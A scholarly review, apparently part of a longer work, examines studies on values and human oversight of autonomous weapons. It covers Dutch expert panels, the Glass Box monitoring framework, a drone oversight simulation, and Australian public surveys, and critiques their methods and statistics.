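The panels followed a procedure called value deliberation, which Pigmans developed in the Delft dissertation *Value Deliberation* (2020) for disputes over public policy, especially water. In the Dutch city of Eindhoven, for example, heavy rain kept flooding streets and basements. Policymakers wanted to widen a river upstream, but the landowners there had no flooding problem and nobody could force them to sell. The parties defended their interests, some refused to speak to each other, and the plan stalled for more than a decade. Pigmans proposed that people in such a deadlock may understand each other better if they first explain the values behind their preferences.

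Pigmans kept the Delphi method's practice of measuring opinions twice but dropped its anonymity and its aim of consensus. In a value deliberation, participants talk to each other directly, and the aim is mutual understanding. It can succeed even if nobody changes their opinion, as long as participants better understand why the others disagree. Talking directly also makes it easier for a senior or confident colleague to sway the others. In the weapons panels, participants filled in their rankings individually but discussed the values on a video call.

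| Step | In the weapons panels |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Formulate alternatives | The researchers supplied the six options |
| 2. Formulate arguments | Participants wrote down an advantage and a disadvantage of each option from A to E |
| 3. Rank | They ranked all six options from most to least acceptable |
| 4. Identify values | For each option from A to E, they chose relevant values from a list of 16 and indicated whether the option threatened or promoted them |
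| 5. Discuss values | They discussed their choices on the call |
| 6. Rank again | They ranked the same six options |
| 7. Compare | They discussed the rankings |
| 8. Evaluate | They reflected on the process and named values missing from the list |

The first three steps were a questionnaire of about 20 minutes, which participants received three days before the call and had to complete before it began. The other five steps took place during the call, with a second questionnaire for steps 4 and 6.

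Pigmans's version lets participants add their own solutions, but Verdiesen and Dignum fixed the options. According to Verdiesen's dissertation, the primary researcher developed them from military and technical knowledge, discussed them with a second researcher and tested them in a pilot. Verdiesen and Dignum acknowledge that this limited the participants' understanding and could have led them to interpret the options differently. Verdiesen and Dignum also left out the "do nothing" option, which Pigmans prescribes because doing nothing is often the most realistic course. In this scenario, that option might have meant clearing the road with human lookouts and without such a weapon.

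The timing of two steps also weakened the discussion. Pigmans wants participants who work from a list of values to be able to add to it while they are identifying values. The weapons experts named the missing values only after their final ranking of the options. Because the researchers calculated the group's scores after the call, participants had to compare their rankings in step 7 without knowing the group's result.

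Verdiesen and Dignum chose value deliberation partly because, in their view, it meets five conditions that the political scientist James Fishkin set for legitimate deliberation:

- Information: all participants get accurate and relevant data.
- Substantive balance: they compare positions by the evidence for each.
- Diversity: the discussion covers all the major positions that the public holds.
- Conscientiousness: participants sincerely weigh the arguments.
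- Equal consideration: they judge a view by the evidence for it, not by who puts it forward.

A procedure can make room for all five, but whether a session meets them depends on who attends and what they discuss. A dozen specialists could hardly represent every major position held by the public. Balance was also incomplete, because participants had to give arguments and values in the questionnaires for options A to E but not for F, the view that no version of this weapon is acceptable.

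### Who took part

Verdiesen and Dignum invited 33 experts, and 14 took part, six in the first session and eight in the second. Twelve produced usable results. Of the other two, one in the first session had not completed the questionnaire beforehand, and one in the second finished ranking before the discussion.

Of the 14 participants, 21% were military and 79% civilian, or three and 11 people. By occupation, 25% worked at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, 8% at a non-governmental organisation, 33% in research, 17% in policymaking and 17% in industry. These occupation figures fit a group of 12 (three, one, four, two and two people) rather than 14, so they appear to describe only the participants with usable results. If so, the rankings include one person from a non-governmental organisation and, depending on who dropped out, one to three military participants.

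The 14 experts had quite different kinds of knowledge. Thirteen had a university degree or doctorate, but only seven had worked with artificial intelligence and only five with drones. Five had seen war or been in a conflict zone.

Verdiesen and Dignum defend the small sample with the concept of information power, which means that a study needs fewer participants when each has more relevant knowledge. They also decided against adding sessions with lay people. Information power justifies a small sample for collecting reasons, because one computer-vision specialist can point out a problem that many others would miss. It doesn't justify one for the rankings, because the order chosen by a group of 12 depends heavily on who accepted the invitation, however much each of them knows.

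As an extra check, they asked four outside experts to comment on the results. Two replied, and both considered the results usable in their work. The message to the experts, which Verdiesen's dissertation reproduces, described the change in the ranking and the remarks about trust but did not include the values the panels had selected. The two experts' approval therefore doesn't support the list of values.

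### People first, machines second

The group ranked the options A, B, E, C, D, F from most to least acceptable before the discussion, and A, B, E, D, C, F afterwards. Both times, the three options in which the weapon does not attack by itself ranked above the two in which it does. This is the study's most robust result because it doesn't depend on any effect of the discussion. The panellists knew the field well and the scenario gave them a good reason to want a fast response, yet as a group they preferred a person to make the decision.

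They also had reasons to hesitate about human control. The advantages they mentioned most were early warning, the soldiers' safety and a quick response to the threat. The disadvantages included a late response, false positives in identification, dehumanisation of the target and automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Asking permission while somebody is aiming at the soldiers risks a late response. It also risks automation bias, and a commander who approves every request adds little control.

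In the first round, the group preferred the version without facial recognition in both pairs, choosing B over E and C over D. After the discussion, it favoured that version only when a human had to approve the attack, as in B and E. Perhaps identification seems more valuable when no person will check the target, whereas when a commander does check, a confident identification may mainly encourage automation bias. This is a guess, because Verdiesen and Dignum do not report the participants' reasons.

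Option F came last both times, but this does not mean everyone accepted the weapon. F is a judgement about the other five options, so it makes little sense to rank it alongside them. Someone who thinks A is fine but all the others are wrong has no clear place to put F. They might put it last, because it is false, or second, to separate what they accept from what they don't.

The group's average ranking could also hide a principled opponent. If one of the 12 put F first and the other 11 put it last, its average place would be about 5.6, still the worst of the six. A separate question asking whether each option is acceptable at all would have shown how many people rejected every option and given them a place to explain why.

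### Did the discussion change anyone's view?

Verdiesen and Dignum conclude that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options. The evidence in the rankings is that C and D swapped fourth and fifth place. How strongly this supports their conclusion depends on how the group's ranking was produced.

The method was a Borda count, in which everyone ranks all the options, each place is worth a fixed number of points, and the organiser adds up the points. In Pigmans's version with four options, first place earns four points, second place earns three, and the highest total wins. In the weapons study the lowest score was best, which is consistent with giving one point for first place and six for last. Both ways of counting rank the options in the same order.

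Suppose five people all put A, B and E in the first three places and F last, and disagree only about the order of C and D. Three of them prefer C at first, but one of the three later switches to D.

| Option | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22 | 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23 |
| D | 3 × 5 + 2 × 4 = 23 | 2 × 5 + 3 × 4 = 22 |

C was ahead and is now behind, although only one of the five people has changed anything. In a group of 12 with the same pattern, a seven-to-five majority would reverse if two people changed their minds.

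The order of C and D can even flip without any of the five people changing their preference between the two. In the starting position, C has 22 points and D has 23. Suppose the two people who prefer D decide that C is worse than having no acceptable option, and move F above it. C drops from fifth to sixth place on both their lists, so its score rises to 24 and D comes out ahead.

Pigmans considered the Condorcet method, which compares options in pairs, but chose the Borda count as more practical because comparing four options in pairs would need six rounds of voting. But once people have written down complete rankings, a researcher can compare any pair without another vote. Verdiesen and Dignum had two rankings from each participant, linked by a personal code, so they could have counted how many people put D above C before and after the discussion. That would have been a more direct test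 than comparing the group's two orders.

The group's order can hide changes in individual rankings as well as exaggerate them. Pigmans tried the method in a workshop on land subsidence with six participants. All six changed their personal rankings after discussing values, but the group's order stayed the same.

At the end of the weapons sessions, the researchers asked participants whether they had changed their rankings. Some had done so deliberately, but most said they hadn't, or hadn't meant to. Verdiesen and Dignum infer that some participants probably changed their order unconsciously. They may be right, but people who rank six fairly similar options twice, several days apart, will often produce slightly different lists because they were unsure the first time or have forgotten what they wrote. The best evidence for a real effect is one participant's remark that the discussion had changed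 how she read the options.

A control group would help to separate these explanations. Its members could rank the options twice, with the same interval between rankings, but discuss something unrelated on the call. If C and D also swapped in that group, the discussion of values would probably not be the cause. Without such a group, the study cannot show that the discussion caused the swap.

The order of the options in the published questionnaires is another reason for doubt. Where participants are asked to rank the options, they are listed, numbered 1 to 6, in the order A, B, E, D, C, F, which is exactly the result of the second ranking. The appendix to Verdiesen's dissertation has the same order in the questionnaires from before and after the discussion, without explanation.

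The appendix does not show what participants saw on their screens. They may have seen the options in this order, but the software may have shuffled them, or the printed list may come from a saved copy of a completed form. If they did see this order, anyone who left the list unchanged would have pushed the group towards that result. Slightly more people doing this in the second round, perhaps because they were in the middle of a call, could have been enough to swap C and D. The match is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not prove that the display influenced participants.

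### Eight values selected and ten missing

Participants chose from 16 values. Six concern what happens to people: safety, harm, suffering, human dignity, privacy and fairness. Four are qualities of the machine: reliability, robustness, predictability and explainability. The other six are accountability, responsibility, blame, trust, proportionality and meaningful human control. Verdiesen and Dignum based the list on the earlier survey and on a pilot with eight researchers. They could not use the pilot's rankings because they could not link the two questionnaires, but they did use its participants' suggestions for missing values.

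The experts highlighted eight values as relevant: safety, meaningful human control, proportionality, accountability, responsibility, predictability, reliability and explainability. None of these was among the nine values in the earlier survey, although five of those nine (blame, trust, harm, human dignity and fairness) were on the new list. This supports the suspicion that the first list was a poor guide to what people in the field consider important. The different scenario may also have contributed to the change, since harm is a more obvious concern when children have died.

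The absence of human dignity is surprising, because participants had mentioned dehumanisation of the target as a disadvantage. A concern may come up when people write reasons in their own words but drop out when they choose from a list. Trust was also not among the eight, yet participants discussed it at the end of the sessions, and Verdiesen and Dignum conclude that trust in the weapon's decision-making is crucial. One participant argued that AI can make decisions with fewer errors than people, for example in automated vehicles. A military participant thought it mattered more to understand the mission and consider which technology suits which situation. Participants most trusted option A, in which the weapon only gives a warning.

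Participants named about ten values that they had missed on the list:

- distinction, necessity and precaution;
- accuracy, usability and security;
- human autonomy and human competences;
- the relationship between human and robot;
- the mental and emotional health of the troops.

Distinction, necessity and precaution are principles of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. Proportionality is another, and was the only one on the original list. These principles are particularly useful for a value hierarchy because they are already close to norms. Distinction, for instance, requires attackers to distinguish between combatants and civilians. Troops' mental health is also useful, because it concerns the people the weapon protects and none of the 16 listed values refers to it directly.

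Verdiesen and Dignum report the eight values for all the options together, without the number of people who chose each value. They don't report which options threatened or promoted which values, although they asked this in the questionnaire. Those answers would have been the most useful to a designer, because "accountability is relevant" could mean that option B protects it or that option C endangers it, and only the second would be a reason to forbid something. Pigmans found that people who tick values online may choose less critically than people who have to write them down. Without the counts, readers can't tell whether this happened here.

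The discussion included some material for the middle layer of a hierarchy. One policymaker wanted the commander to get proper information from the system and to be able to review it. This is nearly a norm, and it would lead to requirements about what the screen shows and how long the commander has to look at it. The proposal still doesn't make the commander answerable to anyone, because it includes no forum. Verdiesen and Dignum left deriving norms and requirements to a later phase of their research.

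Verdiesen and Dignum also acknowledge that the method could not achieve its original aim on this subject. Participants gained more insight into each other's perspectives, but opinions for and against autonomous weapons differ so much that the two don't expect such discussions to produce mutual understanding about whether to deploy the weapons. This fits the advice in the Delft Design for Values Institute's *Project Description*, a guide to the method, that it works best when participants are willing to listen to and cooperate with one another. Verdiesen and Dignum still suggest holding online sessions before the United Nations meetings on autonomous weapons in Geneva, so that the delegates hear views from outside their own circle.

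### What 99% confidence means

Participants disagreed about the 99% confidence figure in options D and E. Military participants who did not specialize in computer vision thought it made the system more reliable. A computer vision expert thought 99% was too uncertain, and that options D and E were no better than the options without a figure because they were harder to understand.

Both reactions make sense. Option C gives no error rate for image recognition, so a reader who moves from C to D goes from no information to what looks like near certainty. The military participants also judged the scenario by their rules of engagement, which specify when they may use force, and by whether the people behind the rock showed hostile intent. People aiming weapons at soldiers show such intent whoever they are, so a positive identification looks like extra confirmation of an existing threat.

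A specialist is more likely to ask what the 99% measures. A recognition program's confidence is a score the program calculates for its own output. The score can be read as the share of correct identifications only if somebody has checked it against real results under similar conditions, such as the same distance, light and dust. The scenario does not mention such a check or specify whether the figure applies to each face or to all three together. If it applies to each, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are correct is about 97%.

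Even a tested accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose a weapon films 1,000 people, 10 of whom belong to the opposing group, and its facial recognition correctly identifies 99% of members and wrongly matches 1% of everyone else. It will pick out about 10 members and about 10 people outside the group, so about half of its matches will be wrong. The three people in the scenario are much more likely than passers-by to be opponents because they are aiming weapons, but the facial recognition does not supply that evidence.

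Verdiesen and Dignum conclude that designers should take participants' backgrounds and expertise into account when they base choices on such discussions. The value hierarchy shows more precisely where the two sides in this dispute differ. Both appealed to reliability, one of the eight values the experts highlighted. They probably also agree on a norm, for example that the weapon must identify people correctly before anyone attacks them. They disagree about whether "99% confidence" is an adequate design requirement under that norm.

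Nobody can check the requirement without knowing what its number refers to. A better requirement would set a maximum number of false identifications per 1,000 people in field trials at 300 metres, including trials with people who are not in the weapon's database. The soldiers and the computer-vision expert might still disagree about how low to set the maximum, but they would be using the same measure.

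## A Dutch drone model whose norms came from existing rules

The two panels were meant to supply the top-level values from which researchers would derive norms and requirements. The dissertation that reports on the panels contains a worked model of an unarmed surveillance drone, with norms and checks, but those norms came from the Dutch armed forces' existing rules. Verdiesen acknowledges not having translated the panels' values into the model's norms.

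### A grid for finding gaps in control

The model belongs to what Verdiesen calls the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, a grid that shows where people have control over a weapon and where they don't. It has three layers. The technical layer covers the machine's inputs, feedback and outputs. The socio-technical layer covers the people who work with it, such as operators who must understand its limits. The governance layer covers the institutions that supervise them. Each layer has a block for the time before, during and after deployment, which makes nine. Verdiesen filled them with the instruments that the Dutch armed forces use for ordinary weapons:

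| Layer | Before | During | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting process, a planning cycle for choosing and attacking targets | Evaluation report to parliament |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement | Forward air controller, who directs the release of weapons | Report on each use of a weapon, which goes to the public prosecutor |
| Technical | Setting for how freely a weapon may fire | Feedback in guided missiles; most weapons have none after launch | Assessment of the damage |

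The blocks depend on each other. The mandate shapes the rules of engagement, for example, and the damage assessment feeds into the report for the prosecutor. The link from the final evaluation back to the next mandate often fails, possibly because a national government writes the evaluation while the UN or NATO writes the mandate.

Autonomous weapons create problems in the middle column. By Verdiesen's definition, nobody can stop such a weapon's attack, so a controller cannot direct its individual actions. The military still runs a targeting process, but no independent institution provides oversight while the weapon is in use. Verdiesen argues that this lack of oversight also weakens accountability afterwards, because a forum cannot independently confirm what happened.

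### Checking a machine from the outside

Verdiesen proposes filling both gaps with the Glass Box method, which Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Governance by Glass-Box*. The method treats the AI system as a black box and checks what goes in and what comes out.

In the interpretation stage, stakeholders break a value down into norms and then into requirements on inputs and outputs. They write each link as a statement of the form "X counts as Y in context C". Aler Tubella and colleagues give the example of a system that decides on mortgages. Stakeholders might agree that, from the customer's point of view, revealing only the information the tax agency already has counts as respecting privacy. The system must then receive no other personal data, which an auditor can check without understanding the algorithm.

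The context is an essential part of the statement. Grossi, Meyer and Dignum, in *Modal logic investigations in the semantics of counts-as*, treat such statements as classifications that hold only relative to a context. The mortgage example shows why. Suppose a bank's interest rate counts as fair if it is at most 1.5 times the central bank's rate. When the central bank's rate is 4%, the bank may charge up to 6%, but when it falls to zero, the bank may charge no interest, which no bank could sustain.

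A counts-as statement is a specification in logical form. Somebody has to decide that it is true, but a computer can then do much of the evaluation. In the observation stage, people or software check each requirement, enter the results and work upwards through the hierarchy to see which norms, and therefore which values, the system has respected in that context.

Verdiesen also applies norms to the operators, so skipping a safety check before take-off is a violation too, and adds a review stage after deployment. In this stage, a forum holds an actor to account, and the findings are used in the interpretation stage for the next deployment.

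Treating the machine as a black box is practical because manufacturers often keep their software secret, and the people who have to follow the monitoring may not have the technical background to understand it. But an outside check can establish only that a drone entered a forbidden zone, not whether the cause was wind, a wrong map or a software fault, and the cause matters a great deal for who should be held responsible. Verdiesen's own value hierarchy for accountability includes insight into the algorithm as a norm, but the Glass Box deliberately does without it.

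### Three limits on a flight

Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021), in *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, tried the method on an autonomous drone that gathers intelligence over an area of operation. The dissertation reuses their drone model. According to Verdiesen, the drone carries no weapons because not everyone on the research team was comfortable working on an autonomous weapon.

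The flight has to respect three norms:

- stay within the area of operation;
- do not cross the restricted operating zone;
- avoid the electronic warfare threat, an area where an opponent may disrupt electronic equipment.

The norm about the restricted zone leads to requirements for the flight path, for example that the drone can plot its route as a series of GPS waypoints. The monitoring process receives the zone's coordinates. After the mission, a person compares these coordinates with the path the drone actually flew and records any crossing as a violation in the debrief report. Planners can use the report to learn lessons for the next mission.

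Even for a norm this simple, a good requirement would also set a recording interval or a safety margin around the zone. If a drone flies at 30 metres per second and records its position every 10 seconds, the recorded points are 300 metres apart, so it could cut across a corner of the zone without a single point falling inside. The electronic warfare norm is harder to check, because jamming can corrupt the GPS record the check relies on.

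The review stage is the weakest part of the model. Verdiesen labels the drone as the actor and the mission debrief as the forum. But a drone cannot explain its conduct, so the actor would have to be a commander or operator, and the people at the debrief would need the authority to question and judge that person.

The model also doesn't fill the gaps that the Glass Box was meant to fill. It assumes that nobody can communicate with the drone in flight, so nobody can notice or prevent a violation before it lands. Verdiesen's diagram puts the check of the flight path in the "during" column, but it takes place after the mission. Finding out late may be tolerable with a surveillance drone, but an armed drone would already have killed the people it should not have attacked. Verdiesen leaves monitoring during the flight to future work.

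### What the simulation tested

The researchers built the model as a Coloured Petri Net. A Petri net is a diagram of states and events in which tokens move from one state to the next as events occur. In the coloured version, the tokens also carry data. The researchers can run the diagram on a computer and track the tokens.

The mission planning part first checks that there is a map and the weather is good enough. It then checks the three limits and calculates a flight path. If something is missing, such as the boundaries of the area of operation, the process loops back to request it. Once the mission is approved, the planner requests a drone, which flies the mission and returns to the pool for the next one. The evaluation part runs two checks in parallel, one on the three limits and one on whether the drone kept to its planned path. Both results go into the debrief report, whether or not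 the drone complied.

The simulation shows that the procedure can be written as definite steps and run from planning to debrief, with limits that people set beforehand and evaluate afterwards. Verdiesen and colleagues call it a toy example but conclude that it demonstrates how a monitoring process can "guarantee human oversight". That conclusion is too strong, because no drone flew, nobody compared a real flight record with real boundaries, and the diagram treats the flight as a single step. The simulation therefore provides no evidence about how often a drone would break the rules or how reliably a reviewer would notice.

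Verdiesen's dissertation describes two ways to evaluate the model but reports no results from either. One is to compute every state the model can reach. That could show, for example, whether any sequence of events lets a drone take off without approval, which a few simulation runs might miss. Software for this exists, but not all researchers have the experience with programming tools needed to use it. The other is to have a researcher, preferably one who had no part in the project, ask experts in military drone flights whether the steps match what really happens. Verdiesen says there was not enough time to validate the simulation or the wider framework.

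### Why the panels' values are missing

The three norms come from what Verdiesen calls existing operational norms at the Dutch Ministry of Defence. These include rules of engagement and the boundaries of areas and zones, which are available before every mission. The researchers based the steps of the process on a US Army manual and conversations with experts at the ministry. Verdiesen also interviewed two air force drone operators and a researcher who used to work in the air force. People's answers shaped the model, but the questions were about how the air force plans, flies and evaluates missions, not about which values matter.

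Verdiesen and colleagues originally planned to elicit values for this model. Their September 2021 article described value elicitation as out of scope "for now" and reported that they were setting up an expert panel to do it. The panels met two months later. In the 2024 dissertation, value elicitation is still out of scope for the model, without the "for now", and the three norms are the same. A reader could easily miss this, because an overview in the dissertation presents the research as a single sequence from eliciting values to deriving norms and requirements and then monitoring them. The concluding chapter acknowledges a gap in that sequence.

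Existing rules already bind the people who fly the drones, and they are concrete enough to check. But a model that begins with them begins in the middle of the hierarchy, and Verdiesen does not state which value each of the three norms serves, so readers have to guess. The restricted zone may serve safety by protecting other aircraft, while avoiding electronic warfare may mainly protect the drone.

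Starting from existing rules also makes it hard to notice what they leave out. A drone could obey all three norms and still film every courtyard in a village. Verdiesen says the model could be extended to cover privacy near a village, and one of the panellists had raised privacy because the weapon's image recognition made them uncomfortable. Using the panels' answers might have changed the norms.

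*Assessing Compliance of Software System Designs to Laws* presents a more recent method that also starts from rules but then works upwards to values. Its design assistant identifies the laws relevant to a system, connects them to societal values and evaluates possible designs against both. Its developers tried it on a wireless baby monitor and on three systems of several autonomous drones, and a group of experts reviewed the results. A similar method could add the missing top layer of values to the Dutch model, but it would derive those values from laws rather than by asking the people whom the drones will film.

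Verdiesen is convinced that the panels' values can be translated into observable norms, both in theory and in practice, but adds that research is needed to establish how far. It looks fairly easy for some values, such as predictability, which could become a maximum distance between the planned and flown paths. Proportionality is much harder because it weighs expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and nobody can make that judgment from a flight record. The panels also chose their values for an armed weapon protecting soldiers, so by the Glass Box's logic, somebody would have to reinterpret them for an unarmed drone.

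### Three people and an average of 99%

A hypothetical example in the dissertation shows how the last step, from norm to requirement, can go wrong. The weapon again encounters the three people behind the rock, identifies them as opponents with 99% confidence, and attacks. The Ministry of Defence later discovers that the software had identified one of them with 97% confidence and the other two with 100%. An outside audit committee then finds that the weapon's criterion was the average confidence for the group.

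The phrase "99% confidence" allows at least three requirements:

| Requirement | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The average is at least 99% | (97 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 99 | Met |
| Each person's score is at least 99% | The lowest score is 97 | Not met |
| The chance that all three identifications are right is at least 99% | 0.97 × 1 × 1 = 0.97 | Not met |

(The last one treats the scores as real probabilities and the errors as independent.)

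Averaging the scores becomes more dangerous as the group grows. If everyone else scored 100%, the weapon would still meet its requirement with one person at 90% in a group of ten, or one person at zero in a group of 100. Checking each person separately prevents this.

The right requirement depends on the norm. A norm that the weapon may attack only people it has reliably identified as opponents protects each person separately, so certainty about two of them cannot make up for doubt about the third. An average would suit a different purpose, such as comparing two recognition programs over thousands of trials.

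The weapon in this example met its requirement. A Glass Box that checked the average would have reported compliance with the requirement, and therefore with the norm and the value above it. The mistake was in the counts-as statement, which the observation stage does not check. People found it only because they looked at the individual scores after the attack.

Verdiesen treats the finding as a problem with a technical requirement. The manufacturer would modify the weapon, and a committee would review its legality before anyone used it again. These steps would fix this weapon. But whether 97% is enough to attack someone is not a technical question, and engineers shouldn't have to answer it alone. The norm should state that the threshold applies to each person separately.

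## Australian stakeholders and citizens design military systems

In the Dutch project, experts chose values, and the researchers then built a model from rules the armed forces already had. An Australian programme tried to connect values to the design of a machine. A small group of specialists first named values and turned them into features, and nearly 2,000 members of the public then chose among such features on a limited budget.

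Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken led the programme at the University of New South Wales in Canberra. She has a doctorate in the ethics and philosophy of technology and has been a Dutch army reservist since 2000. In *Value Sensitive Design for autonomous weapon systems*, Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023) argued that value sensitive design, which Friedman and colleagues developed, can also be used for autonomous weapons. The Australian government funded the research through a defence research centre. According to UNSW Canberra (2023), the aim was a framework to help the Australian defence organisation design, develop and use autonomous systems ethically.

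### Seventeen people at a virtual whiteboard

In *Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues (2023) began by interviewing seven of the 18 people they had invited from industry, universities and non-governmental organisations. They asked about threats to Australia, because someone who names a threat also reveals a value they think is at stake. Every interviewee was worried about climate change, which was unexpected for a project on military technology.

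The next stage was a Group Decision Room, an online focus group in which participants write anonymously and at the same time. The researchers invited 46 people, and 17 came to a single two-hour session: five engineers, four people from law, three from ethics and five from other fields. They joined a video call, named themselves after fruits or animals, and wrote on virtual sticky notes on a shared whiteboard. As in a Delphi study, anonymity was meant to limit the influence of rank and personality, but participants could react to each other immediately instead of waiting for the next round.

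They had four exercises:

1. List threats to Australia and vote on them.
2. Propose autonomous systems that could reduce those threats.
3. Name every value relevant to any autonomous system.
4. Take one system, pick its most important values, mark where they clash, and translate each value into a norm, a required behaviour or a design requirement.

In the fourth exercise, the stakeholders themselves built what amounts to a value hierarchy, although they had only part of two hours to do it. They worked mostly on three systems.

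| System | Values they considered important | Some of the features they proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone that plants trees | Integrity, privacy, being buildable | Limits on where it operates, several uses, low cost |
| Vessel that clears mines | Reliability, protection of marine life and non-combatants, transparency, accuracy, cost, safety | A human in the loop, thorough testing, many sensors, destruction of valuable data if the vessel is lost |
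| Drone that drops bombs | Trust, distinction, control, reliability, accountability, humanitarian law, explainability, awareness of limits, traceability, security | A designated human who accounts for the outcome, a log of decisions, contact with a human before an attack, release of videos for review by a third party |

The group that designed the bomb-dropping drone treated accountability more completely than any other participants in the Dutch, Estonian or Australian studies. The designated human is the actor who has to answer, the log and videos are evidence, and the third party could be the forum that the human answers to. The group didn't settle who the third party would be or what it could do to the designated human, but the Dutch accountability requirements and the Estonian focus groups' answers included no forum.

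Participants listed 51 values in the third exercise. The researchers had shown them an example list from the literature, and acknowledge that this partly explains why participants named familiar principles such as accountability, traceability, control and trust. The differences between systems are more informative. Participants listed privacy for the tree-planting drone but for neither military machine, even though a drone that films its bombings would also film people living nearby.

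The group also identified a conflict between having a human in the loop and responding quickly. It concluded that the conflict came mainly from distrust of autonomous systems, not from technical limits. This conclusion is only partly convincing. People who trust the machine may not want to ask a human first, but asking takes time whether or not they trust the machine.

The researchers note that seventeen people are too few to show how common any of these views are. The group included former military experts. It had no serving members of the Australian Defence Force because including them would have complicated ethics approval and delayed the project beyond its funding.

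### A submarine, a drone and a cost meter

For the larger survey, the researchers used participatory value evaluation, the budgeted choice task with written explanations. Dutch economists and policy researchers developed it for government decisions, and about 30,000 Dutch citizens had used it to advise their government on relaxing COVID-19 restrictions. In the Australian version, participants chose parts of a machine instead of policies.

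The researchers picked the mine-clearing vessel, which became a submarine, and the bomb-dropping drone so they could compare a defensive system with an offensive one. Some features came from the Group Decision Room, and the researchers wrote the others. Experts on autonomous systems then checked whether the features and costs were reasonable.

*Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 1,980 Australians from a commercial online panel, collected between March and May 2023. Participants designed military systems within a budget that covered at most about a quarter of the available options. A meter on the screen turned from green to orange to red as they spent the budget, and they could not submit a design that exceeded it.

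Participants could change the submarine's design with four sliders, each with four positions and starting at the lowest. The sliders controlled human involvement in decisions, the number of sonar sensors, the number of batteries, and the share of components from Australia and its allies. By default, the submarine would detonate a mine by itself once it had identified it with 99% confidence.

Participants could add or leave out each of seven drone features: extra battery power, video recordings of bombings, human-assisted decision-making, a geographical restriction, a mode for flying in swarms, a clasp for spreading seeds and an emergency communication system. The standard drone chose and struck targets by itself, and participants read that it had hit the intended target in 98% of cases.

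The researchers weighted the answers to make the sample resemble the Australian population. They divided participants into 42 groups by gender (two categories), age (seven) and education (three). Each group's weight was its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. For example, if women in their thirties with a degree made up 4% of the population but 5% of the sample, each of their answers would count as 0.8 of an answer. This corrects for imbalances in gender, age and education, but not for other ways in which people who join online survey panels may differ from those who don't.

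### What "a third opposed" means

Before the design tasks, participants chose a statement about technologies that can detect and strike a target with little or no human intervention.

| Answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Support developing them | 54% |
| Don't support it unless they are better than humans at detecting and striking targets | 25% |
| Don't support it even if they are better than humans | 8% |
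| Don't know | 13% |

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues add the two middle rows together and describe 33% of participants as opposed. They contrast this with the design tasks, in which these people chose many combinations of features, with varying degrees of human control. They take this as a sign that public opinion is more nuanced than answers to a direct question suggest.

But the answers to the direct question already contained most of the nuance. Three quarters of the "opponents" had made their opposition depend on performance, and the survey then described a drone with a 98% hit rate. Someone who thought that was better than a human pilot could accept the drone without changing their mind. Only the 8%, about 160 people, rejected such weapons regardless of performance, and the article does not report their designs separately.

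### How much human control people added

For the submarine, 31% of participants left human control at the lowest position, 61% moved the slider one step, 6% moved it two steps and 1% moved it all the way.

The one-step setting required the submarine to ask permission only when it was less than 99% certain that an object was a mine. Including submarines with this setting, 92% could detonate a mine without asking anyone. Only 7% of participants wanted a person to approve every detonation. The one-step setting, which 61% chose, has the same weakness as the 99% figure in the Dutch scenario, because a submarine that was 99% certain a rock or a diver's equipment was a mine would not ask permission before detonating it.

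Participants spent more on other things. Most (78%) added at least some sensors, and a quarter wanted at least half of the components to come from Australia and its allies. Many defended local sourcing by saying that Australia is a remote island continent that has to look after itself, or that local production creates jobs. Some no longer trusted Australia's allies but had no good way to express this because the slider counted allied components towards Australia's self-sustainability.

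For the drone, 28% added human-assisted decision-making. The most popular features were video recordings (40%), emergency communication (39%) and extra batteries (32%).

Participants often wrote that a human must be involved when lives are at stake, and that this matters less deep underwater. Yet 69% added some human control to the submarine, while only 28% added it to the drone, which drops bombs near people. The format probably explains the discrepancy, because the submarine offered a small first step, whereas human control over the drone was all or nothing. If the drone's feature is closer to the submarine's "always ask permission" option, the 28% should be compared with the 7% who chose that option, and this comparison fits the written explanations. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues warn that the two tasks differ in too many ways to compare the numbers directly.

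### The clusters

Averages can hide groups of people who want opposite things. To find such groups, the researchers used latent class cluster analysis, which assumes that the population consists of a few hidden groups, each with its own probability of choosing each feature. Software estimates the group sizes and probabilities that make the observed choices most likely. Adding groups never makes the fit worse, so the researchers chose the number of groups using a score that penalises every extra parameter. Lower scores are better. For the submarine, the score was 15,017 with three groups, 14,833 with four and 14,899 with five, so they used four. For the drone, three groups scored best.

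The submarine results are average slider positions, where 0 is the lowest position and 100 the highest. One step is therefore 33.

| Submarine cluster | Batteries | Human control | Sensors | Australian and allied components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (69% of participants) | 30 | 27 | 40 | 43 |
| 2 (15%) | 69 | 8 | 38 | 28 |
| 3 (8%) | 16 | 71 | 17 | 18 |
| 4 (9%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Most people spread their budget over everything. The second cluster spent it on making the submarine work well. One participant expressed a common view among people who bought batteries and sensors: "As long as the device is reliable and sensitive then autonomous functionality is fine". The third cluster put human control first. Even in this cluster, a third of the members had supported autonomous weapons when asked directly, while 54% had not.

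The fourth cluster hardly touched the sliders. The researchers suggest that these people had technical trouble, didn't want any of the features or weren't taking the survey seriously. A lack of interest seems more likely than a protest, because 33% of them had opposed autonomous weapons, the same as in the whole sample, while 23% had answered "don't know", compared with 13% overall. Nearly all of them count among the 31% who "chose" a fully autonomous submarine. Without this cluster, the figure would be about 24%.

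For the drone, the numbers are the percentage of each cluster that added a feature.

| Drone feature | Everyone | Cluster 1 (58%) | Cluster 2 (23%) | Cluster 3 (19%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video recordings | 40 | 42 | 34 | 38 |
| Emergency communication | 39 | 28 | 100 | 0 |
| Extra batteries | 32 | 45 | 0 | 29 |
| Human-assisted decisions | 28 | 0 | 42 | 99 |
| Geographical restriction | 26 | 30 | 16 | 23 |
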